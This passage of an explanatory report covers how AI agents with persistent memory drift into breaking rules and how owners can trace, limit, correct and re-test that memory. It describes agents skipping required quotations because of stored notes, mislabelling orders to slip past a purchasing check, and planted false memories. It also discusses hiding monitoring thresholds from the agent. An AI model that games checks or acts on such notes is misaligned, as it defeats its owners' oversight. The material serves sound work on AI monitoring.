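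In another test, the rule required the agent to send out raw user records under an authorised agreement, and a comment warned that auditors had found this unlawful. The agent can't tell from the text alone whether such a comment is genuine or forged. A careful engineer would stop and ask, and an employer would probably want the agent to do the same. Saebo and colleagues left refusals out of the score, which covers only obeying or breaking the rule, so an agent gets no credit for stopping to ask.

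According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), goal drift emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. It would therefore be harder to spot in service than in these tests.

### What traces and replays can show

An execution trace is a timestamped log of the memories, tools and documents that an agent used. The owners can narrow the search for a cause by comparing the traces of repeated runs. If the agent opened note 41 in every run where it skipped the second quotation, and in no other run, note 41 may be the cause. But the agent may also have opened note 17 in those runs, because the search returns both notes for the same requests. The trace shows which items the agent accessed, but it can't establish which of them changed the agent's behaviour. AgingBench's diagnosis can suggest whether the agent failed to write, retrieve or use a memory correctly,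 but it doesn't identify the responsible note either.

A longer log may not help. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that if an agent retrieves the same number of memories every time, its log of retrievals and outcomes cannot determine how much any one memory contributes to its success. The simplest case has four notes, two of which reach the model at a time. Let $b$ be the success rate without notes, and let each note $i$ add $v_i$. If every note is worth $s$ more than the owners thought, and the starting rate is $2s$ lower, the predicted success rate with notes $i$ and $j$ is

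$$(b - 2s) + (v_i + s) + (v_j + s) = b + v_i + v_j$$

The prediction hasn't changed, so the owners can't tell from the log whether the notes are generally helpful or generally harmful. More requests don't help, because the agent retrieves exactly two notes for each one. Once every pair has appeared, the owners can tell from the log that one note is better than another, but they can find each note's individual value only if the agent sometimes retrieves a different number of notes. In this example, one request with a single note and one with three would be enough.

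Behnam checked 55 configurations of fourteen standard memory benchmarks and found that the log did not determine the value of any memory in any of them. On a version of the HotpotQA benchmark with a shared store, varying the number of retrieved memories and including neglected ones raised the share of memories whose value the log determined from 0.1 to 79.7 per cent. These changes reduced accuracy by 2.6 points on that benchmark, while accuracy on another rose by 2.7 points. The proof applies to owners who have only the log, whereas owners with a memory snapshot can run experiments.

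Recorded replay is one way to do so. The software saves the model's replies, the tool results and the retrieved text, and can then reconstruct a run without contacting a supplier again. Playing everything back shows what happened but not why, because the model's replies also come from the recording. To test a cause, an investigator deletes or replaces one event and lets the agent run again from that point. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) finds this approach in several recent systems. As with the frozen reference copy, the test works only until the new run needs a tool result that nobody recorded.

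Changing one event may also leave two explanations open. Suppose the agent wrongly tells the night operator that Harlow no longer sells motors. It stores the mistake, and she changes her next request to "Who else sells them?" Either the stored mistake or her new question could explain why Harlow never appears again. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates such routes in simulated conversations. It creates four versions of a conversation by giving either the correct or the mistaken answer to the software that updates memory and, independently, to the software that writes the user's next question. If only the versions with the mistaken memory go wrong, the error spread through memory.

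### Two notes that matter only together

The most direct test of a suspect memory is to remove or alter it while keeping everything else fixed. Dabas and colleagues did this with whole sets of memories in their memory-drift experiments. The results can be misleading when the test is used on individual notes.

The workshop's agent has begun to buy £800 motors on one quotation, and its traces point to two notes:

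- Note A: "Repairs don't need a second quotation."
- Note B: "Motor replacements count as repairs."

The owners run the same motor request 100 times with each combination of notes:

| Notes in memory | Runs that skip the second quotation |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| A only | 3 |
| B only | 2 |
| A and B | 62 |

An investigator who removes note A from the current memory sees violations fall from 62 to 2 and might reasonably conclude that A was the cause. If she had removed note B instead, violations would have fallen to 3, and she would have blamed B. If she adds the two effects, the notes seem to account for 119 violations, although together they added only 60. A colleague who adds each note separately to an empty memory sees almost no change and concludes that neither was the cause.

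All four results are needed to see that the notes act together. The interaction is the effect of the pair beyond the sum of their separate effects:

$$62 - 3 - 2 + 2 = 59$$

The Shapley value is a common way to divide the responsibility. It averages a note's effect over every order in which the notes could have arrived. Note A adds 1 violation if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its share is 30.5. Note B adds 0 if it comes first and 59 if it comes second, so its share is 29.5.

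That nearly equal division does not show which note is at fault. Note A is correct, because the accounts office did exempt repairs. The agent created note B by turning the day operator's advice about filing invoices into a general rule. Deleting A would stop the violations, but the agent would then wait for second quotations when a machine had broken down. The owners need to consult the purchasing rules to see that B is the note to correct.

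Duplicates produce the opposite error. If a nightly tidying job stores note B again as "File motors under repairs", removing either copy has no effect because the other still works. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same is true of any group of $r$ interchangeable harmful memories. If the group causes a loss of $\Delta$, the Shapley value instead gives each memory a share of $-\Delta/r$.

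They then planted false memories in long conversations and asked an agent 745 questions, with five memories retrieved for each. When there was one false memory, removing memories one at a time led to a correct answer in 87.2 per cent of cases. When two false memories repeated the same error, this fell to 6.3 per cent. Their method, MeClear, which samples many combinations of memories, led to a correct answer in 89.6 per cent of cases with one false memory and 68.4 per cent with two. In the 85 cases where two memories jointly caused the error, removing memories one at a time never identified exactly the right pair.

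MeClear often removes too many or too few memories. It found exactly the right set in 47 per cent of all cases, compared with 54.2 per cent for another method, ProxySPEX, though MeClear restored more correct answers. Testers could try all 32 combinations of five retrieved notes, but ten notes have 1,024 combinations, and running each 100 times would take over 100,000 runs. A trace that narrows down which notes may have caused the problem is therefore valuable.

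Removing a note shows its effect only under the tested conditions, which include the request, the model and the other notes present. *MemCredit* (2026) therefore treats a memory's contribution as specific to its context, not as a property of the memory. If the owners remove a note by deleting it from the store, the search may return another in its place, and the test then measures the effect of both changes. Yang and colleagues avoid this by fixing the set of retrieved memories and leaving out members of that set without searching again.

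### Provenance and missing records

Provenance records would have made the motor case much easier, because the owners would have seen that A came from the accounts office and B from a remark about invoices. If the agent can't alter it, such a record proves where a note came from, but not that the note is true or that it affected a particular order.

Once somebody has identified a bad note, provenance can also help trace its consequences. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) links a faulty memory to the claims, plans and tool actions that followed from it, then sets aside those with independent support. For example, a motor order would not need attention if the agent had obtained two quotations anyway.

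Few organisations seem to have records of this kind. Richard and colleagues report that developers seldom record provenance when an agent creates a memory. But they infer this partly from how few deployed systems detect drift, and nobody appears to have counted how many developers record provenance. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, because a company could keep good records without using them to look for drift. Execution traces may be more common. One of their interviewees described efforts to log agents' complete sequences of tool calls and check them against predefined rules.

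Nannini and colleagues explain that a provider under European law that can't replay tool choices and memory updates can't tell whether a change in behaviour is ordinary variation or a move outside what the assessment covered. Storage limits make this worse, because investigators who start in the third month may find the current note but not the wording it replaced.

Owners can't reliably add provenance to old notes. If the workshop starts recording it today, the notes from earlier months will still have no known source. The owners can test on a snapshot whether one of those notes makes the agent skip a quotation, but if they don't know who gave the instruction, they may not be able to tell whether that person had the authority to waive the rule.

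## Keeping approval valid by limiting memory, correcting it and re-testing

Once the workshop's owners know that a note has led their agent to break a rule, they can delete the note. But the agent will keep writing new ones, and its approval was based on 500 tests with an empty memory. To keep the approval valid, the owners have to limit what the agent can remember, correct its memory reliably, or re-test it at the right times.

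### Six ways to limit memory

The simplest limit is to give the agent no memory. Every request then starts from the state that the testers examined, although edits to the shared documents can still change the answers. The operators have to repeat themselves every day. The owners also lose any other benefit of the memory, which can be smaller than they expect, as with the hospital agent that stored every finished task.

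Clearing the memory at each handover limits the agent to the lessons of a single shift. It also makes realistic testing much easier. Testers can simulate 500 separate shifts, each starting from the certified memory, and make one test request at a random point in each. The trials are independent, and they cover memories like those the agent will have in service, because no memory is older than one shift. The main drawback is the loss of continuity. If the day operator has half completed an order for motors, the agent will have no record of it at night and may order them again. A reset also doesn't remove the agent's old reports from the shared folder.

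With a read-only memory, the owners store supplier details and machine specifications, test the agent with exactly that content, and never let the agent change it. The agent can't drift through experience, but its facts go out of date. If deliveries move to the rear gate, for example, somebody has to edit the memory, but that edit is at least a declared change that can prompt a test.

A person could instead approve each note before the agent stores it. Careful selection helps, as it did for the hospital agent, but reviewers miss things. Suppose the agent proposes 30 notes a day, one in a hundred is harmful, and the reviewer catches nine in ten of the harmful ones. The chance that at least one harmful note is stored within 30 days is 59 per cent. The reviewer may also become less careful over time. In responses to a US government consultation on agent security, Anthropic and Perplexity both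 warned of approval fatigue, in which people who see many confirmation prompts start to accept them without scrutiny. Some notes are also harmful only in combination. A reviewer who had forgotten the note exempting repairs from a second quotation might see nothing wrong with "Motor replacements count as repairs."

The owners can also let the memory grow but keep the rules on action outside it. Richard and colleagues call this partitioned adaptation. The parts responsible for action stay frozen, and only designated parts, such as memory, may change. In the workshop, the purchasing software would reject any order above £500 without two quotations on file. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a related design for vehicles and drones. A monitor checks the machine-learning controller, and a simpler, verified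 controller takes over if the monitor detects unsafe behaviour.

A fixed rule works only if the agent can't influence the facts that the rule depends on. Suppose the purchasing software exempts repairs from its rule on quotations, but relies on the agent to mark which orders are repairs. An agent with the note about motor replacements will mark an £800 motor as a repair, and the software will accept the order with only one quotation. The software should therefore identify repairs from a source the agent can't edit, such as the accounts office's list of repair jobs.

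Finally, the owners can save memory snapshots, test them, and restore the last one that passed when something goes wrong. The agent then loses every useful lesson it has learned since that snapshot, and it may start sending drivers to the front gate again. The snapshot may also contain the harmful note if the tests didn't cover its effects. Rollback doesn't reverse what the agent has done since the snapshot. Google Cloud has called for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them as a unit. This would work for a draft order but not for a motor that somebody has already fitted.

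| Limit | What the agent keeps | Main cost | Where the old test results still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing between sessions | Operators repeat everything | All requests, while the documents stay the same |
| Reset at each handover | One shift's notes | Unfinished work and long-term lessons | Requests within a shift, if the tests covered memories of that age |
| Read-only memory | Facts fixed at approval | Facts go out of date | All requests, until somebody edits the memory or documents |
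| Approval before writing | Notes that a person accepts | Reviewers' time, and the notes they misjudge | Memories like those in the tests |
| Fixed rules outside memory | Everything | No protection where a decision needs judgement | Claims that the software enforces |
| Checkpoints with rollback | Everything up to the restored snapshot | Lessons learned since then | The restored snapshot, if it was tested |

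Some of these limits are already in products. Tencent Cloud's Agent Runtime runs each session on its own virtual machine and clears the memory when the session ends. Anthropic's memory stores keep old versions, so a rollback is possible for as long as those versions are kept.

### The objection that freezing defeats the purpose

Organisations buy agents with memory because they want the memory, which is the obvious objection to limiting it. Richard and colleagues likewise argue that freezing the naval agent's state would preserve the certified configuration but compromise the capability. This is a valid objection to a complete freeze or a reset at every watch.

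It is much weaker against a partial limit on memory. The relieving officer needs to know where each contact has been, when, and which sensor observed it, but she doesn't need a bare label the agent attached to a contact five hours ago, or a note that the previous officer disliked being disturbed about small boats. The agent could keep sensor records for the whole voyage, let its own inferences expire after an hour unless a new observation supports them, and clear personal preferences at the end of each watch. The second officer would then have seen Contact 31 as a slow, unidentified radar track. The agent might have guessed "fishing vessel" again, but the guess would have been recent and the missing identification easier to notice.

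In some jobs, designers can't easily predict which memories will be worth keeping. An agent that helps a research group for a year may benefit from odd details that no designer would have listed. Its owners can let it remember freely if they either accept a narrower approval, which covers only what fixed rules enforce, or pay for more frequent testing.

### One wrong fact and three derived items

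Whatever limit the owners choose, some wrong facts will get into memory. To correct one, they have to:

1. Decide which item is authoritative.
2. Change the wrong one and record who authorised the change.
3. Find the summaries, copies and plans that depend on it.
4. Confirm that these have changed too, and that the agent now acts on the correct fact.

Richard and colleagues call the first step "state adjudication" and use "propagation" for carrying the correction through to everything that depends on it. They add a capability called "bounded renewal", which means setting a new baseline after a change to the model, software or policy without discarding everything the agent has learned.

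Suppose the day operator misreads a worn label on 3 March and tells the agent that the lathe takes size 6205 bearings. The correct size is 6204. By the time anyone notices, on 20 March, the agent has used the note to produce three more items:

| Item | Text | What happens if the owners delete only the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original note | "Lathe bearing: 6205" | It disappears |
| Summary | "Lathe and mill take the same bearing, so stock one size" | The agent looks up the mill's bearing, which is a 6205, and orders it for the lathe |
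| Copy in the night shift's store | "Lathe 6205, confirmed by day shift" | The agent orders the wrong size at night |
| Plan | "1 April: order four 6205 for lathe service" | The order goes out on 1 April |

The summary is the hardest to find because it doesn't contain the number. Someone who searches the memory for "6205" will find and correct the copy and the plan, and reasonably believe the job is done.

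Deleting the original can also make the repair harder. If every derived item links to its source, deleting the source breaks those links. A nightly tidying job might then combine the summary with the note about the mill and recreate "Lathe bearing: 6205". It is safer to mark the original as superseded, attach the correct value, and follow the links from there. Each linked item must then be checked to see whether it still holds. For example, a reminder that the lathe is due for service in April came from the same conversation but needs no change.

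A search that finds each dependent item 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, may still miss at least one. It finds all of them 73 per cent of the time if there are three, and 35 per cent of the time if there are ten.

The first step isn't always as easy as it is here, where the manufacturer's manual clearly outranks an operator's more recent remark. Sometimes the newest item is the right one, as with the delivery gate, where the latest instruction is the one to follow. Richard and colleagues recommend testing how a memory is governed, including who may write to it, who may retrieve it, whether each item's origin is visible, and whether the owners can roll it back or verify that the agent has forgotten something.

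In the last step, the owners should use ordinary requests as well as direct questions. *STALE* showed that a model can recognise that a fact is out of date and still go along with a request that assumes the fact is current. The workshop's agent might correctly state that the lathe takes a 6204, then order 6205s when somebody asks for "the usual bearings for the lathe service".

Timing matters as well, because damage can accumulate until every copy is corrected. If the third officer corrects the label on contact 31 at 04:05 but an allied ship's display shows the old label until 04:30, somebody may act on the old label in between. The workshop's owners can hold any order that depends on the suspect note until they have finished correcting it, but a warship often can't wait.

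### How well correction methods work

Experiments published in 2026 tested parts of this sequence, with mixed results. CUPMem, the prototype tested on *STALE*, did much better at deciding which entries were still valid, but it passed fewer than half of the ordinary requests, in which the agent has to use a corrected fact in a plan. MeClear, which looks for the memories behind a wrong answer, found exactly the right set in fewer than half of cases, so owners who relied on it would often delete too much or too little.

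*No Attacker Needed* provides the best experimental evidence that removing a sentence from memory may leave its effects in place. On the hospital databases, the stored code kept applying conventions after the text describing them was gone. That code was a derived item, like the workshop's plan for 1 April.

Richard and colleagues describe several methods aimed more directly at derived items. Certified state reversion traces a limited set of decisions back to the records that authorised them and reverses those decisions, but it discards any dependencies formed since the snapshot. MemTX, a method by Li and colleagues, records the links from a belief to its summaries, shared copies and tool actions, and repairs them automatically after a correction. Ding and colleagues propose searching beyond the entries a correction touches directly, to other parts of memory that it affects structurally. In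 the workshop, this search could lead from the lathe's bearing to the rule about stocking one size.

Richard and colleagues give no success rates for these methods, and they caution that many of the approaches they review come from preprints and have not been validated in military command and control. They add that current systems often have difficulty keeping a correction consistent across several subagents and sessions.

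### Proposals for when to test again

Even a corrected memory keeps changing, so the owners need a rule for when to repeat the tests. The simplest rule is an expiry date. Nuclear power plants, for example, undergo periodic safety reviews, usually every ten years. If the workshop's approval expired every 90 days, a harmful note written at a random time could affect the agent for about 45 days on average before the next test. An agent that had been idle all quarter would also be tested for no good reason.

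Renewal after listed changes avoids the unnecessary tests. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical systems, states the underlying principle that evidence for one configuration can't be presumed valid after a material change. Richard and colleagues mention screening rules that determine which evidence remains valid after a declared update. A new embedding model, for instance, might invalidate the workshop's tests of document search but not its tests of the purchasing software. Predetermined change control plans apply the same logic in advance. For memory, it is hard to decide which notes are material. A list of material changes might include any note that names a supplier but omit the note "Motor replacements count as repairs."

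Under behaviour-triggered re-accreditation, a measured change in the agent's behaviour reopens its approval, whatever caused the change. Richard and colleagues attribute the idea to Sidhu and colleagues (2026) and say it is modelled on aviation and nuclear power. For teams of agents, Richard and colleagues suggest that the rule should refer to a class of stability indicators, so that testers can replace an indicator as the evidence improves without rewriting the rule. This is sensible, provided that the owners can't quietly switch to an easier indicator after a bad month. Richard and colleagues also want to prevent the system from learning the thresholds, which for the workshop means keeping them out of any folder its agent can search.

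#### ARC and approval that depends on performance

*ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance; Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes tying a robot's permission to operate to its current performance. The proposal comes from Wybe Labs, a company that also developed two of ARC's three layers. The first layer tests the AI model, the second certifies the complete robot, and the third authorises one robot to do one kind of task at one site.

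A robot starts with provisional permission and earns full status through supervised work. In an example for an institution with vulnerable occupants, full status requires at least 400 supervised hours, at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, a score of at least 98 per cent for following the fallback procedure, and no unresolved injury or near miss. If the robot later fails the conditions for keeping its status, its permission is suspended and its autonomy drops by one level, both automatically.

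ARC also limits autonomy according to how a robot learns. On its scale from A0 to A5, a robot that is frozen, or whose updates need approval, can reach A4. A robot that learns on site can reach A3. One that learns from a whole fleet can reach only A2 unless each site controls its own updates. An agent that keeps notes in one workshop would presumably count as learning on site, and agents that share a memory store across several workshops would count as learning from a fleet. Owners who wanted more autonomy would then have to give up some learning, which seems fair.

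The performance thresholds are less strict than they look. A limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions occur at random, a robot whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 26 per cent chance of failing because it needs two or more in that time. A robot with twice that rate has a 41 per cent chance of passing. Eide and Holt call the thresholds informed proposals that still lack empirical validation, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed.

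Automatic suspension also carries a risk. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous if a robot is balancing or carrying a load. Suspending the naval agent in the middle of a watch could leave the officer without a picture of the sea, so the ship would need a tested fallback.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents in general. It makes behaviour part of the state on which an agent's authority depends. It treats an unexpected action as evidence to assess, not automatically as a failure. If an AI system makes the assessment, its result must include enough information about its source, scope, freshness and uncertainty. This requirement is important because a system that suspended agents based on the verdicts of the automated judge in *Remembering More, Risking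 More* would have been wrong about half the time.

#### Autonomy certificates and living assurance cases

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certificates that an independent body would issue to developers, so that other developers and agents know how an agent behaves. It defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats an agent's level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability.

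Memory can undo such a decision. If an agent designed for an approver stores the note "operator always agrees to bearings", it may stop asking, and its user becomes an observer for those orders. The certificate would then be wrong even if the agent ordered the right bearings every time. Testers can measure how often the agent asks for confirmation, and a change in that rate would be a natural reason to renew the certificate. The level of autonomy doesn't indicate whether the agent chooses good suppliers.

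Organisations can also keep the assurance case up to date. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping versioned specifications of what each component assumes and what its outputs should satisfy, and updating them as the model, the operating conditions and the evidence from service change. For the workshop, one assumption might be that no note in memory waives the quotation rule. Software could flag the related claim in the assurance case whenever such a note appeared.

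Software can update the evidence in such a case, but it should not change the claims. If it replaced "flags 95 per cent of suspicious contacts" with "flags 86 per cent" as the warship's agent got worse, the case would always match the agent's behaviour and the decline would never trigger a test.

| Proposal | Trigger | A likely false alarm | A change it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A date | An idle agent with an unchanged memory | A harmful note written the day after a test |
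| Listed changes | A new model, a new tool or a specified kind of note | A harmless note that names a supplier | Two notes that do harm only together |
| Behaviour-triggered re-accreditation | A measured change in behaviour | Chance variation, or a change in the work | Rare violations |
| ARC | Failed performance conditions, or an incident | An unlucky run of interventions | Mistakes that nobody notices |
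| Autonomy certificate | A change in the user's role (the natural trigger) | A new routine that the owners have approved | Worse decisions at the same level of autonomy |
| Updated assurance case | Evidence against a claim or an assumption | A mistaken automated judge | Behaviour that no claim covers |

Regulators have long used expiry dates and listed changes for other technologies. The other four have been proposed for agents or robots but have no field results. An expiry date combines well with a behavioural trigger, since the date limits how long a missed change can last and the trigger can prompt an earlier test.

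### Runtime assurance in the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, runtime assurance, is that an agent's accumulated state and actions should continue to satisfy the properties validated before deployment. Accumulated state should therefore be checked even when no one has declared a change.

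The principle divides the work among several parties:

| Party | Duties |
|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | Protect against manipulated skills and documents, check new information before it enters long-term memory, and build checkpoints that allow rollback |
| Organisation that deploys it | Isolate sessions, set the thresholds for intervention, and maintain policies on keeping, accessing and rolling back memory |
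| Cloud platform | Keep each session's state separate and clear it when the session ends |
| Shared | Run continuous monitoring and drift detection independently of the agent, without relying on its own reports |

At the workshop, the company that sold the agent would have to make rollback possible, and the owners would have to decide when to use it. The platform must clear each session, but that would not have removed the Harlow note, which the agent keeps in a separate store so that it outlasts the session.

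Monitoring, the shared duty, is the one most likely to be neglected, because the developer, the platform or an independent party may run it and each could assume that another is doing so. A contract should name one of them. The duties under this principle include rollback but not the search for derived items, so an organisation could fulfil all of them and still order the wrong bearings on 1 April. The Consensus is not a policy document and binds nobody. According to the companion report, the practices behind its principles vary considerably in maturity.

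### Why there is no validated threshold

The Singapore principle requires the organisation that deploys an agent to set a threshold but does not provide a figure. Richard and colleagues call calibration a primary unresolved issue and accept that behaviour-triggered re-accreditation depends on unvalidated thresholds. Nobody has established how large a change in behaviour, or what kind, should lead to a new test, a rollback or the agent's retirement.

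One reason is that few deployed systems seem to detect drift, so there is little record of how much an agent's behaviour had changed before it caused harm. Another is noise. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which seven of ten recent methods for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than run-to-run variation. A threshold is of little use if testers can't distinguish a change in behaviour from random variation.

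Even with perfect data, one threshold would not suit everyone. Suppose the workshop runs 200 independent test requests a month. At approval the agent broke a rule in 2 per cent of trials, and the owners cannot tolerate 5 per cent. They could order a full re-test after six violations in a month, or wait for eight:

| Re-test after | False alarm in a given month, if the rate is still 2% | Missed in a given month, if the rate has reached 5% |
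|---|---|---|
| 6 or more violations | 21% | 6% |
| 8 or more violations | 5% | 21% |

With the lower threshold, the owners would almost certainly have at least one false alarm in a year. That is acceptable if a full re-test takes an afternoon, but not if it puts a ship out of service for a month. The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of a false alarm and of a missed change, and Richard and colleagues deliberately leave judgements about what is acceptable to the authority that fields the system.

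To validate a threshold, researchers would have to follow many agents with separate memories, test them at regular intervals, record which ones later caused harm, and then check on other agents whether the threshold would have given a warning in time. Neither ARC's 400 hours nor the Agent Stability Index's 0.75 is based on such a study. Owners can still choose a provisional figure, as long as they write down its expected false alarms and misses. The incoming operator should get that record along with the agent, because she may have to decide what to do about a month with seven violations.
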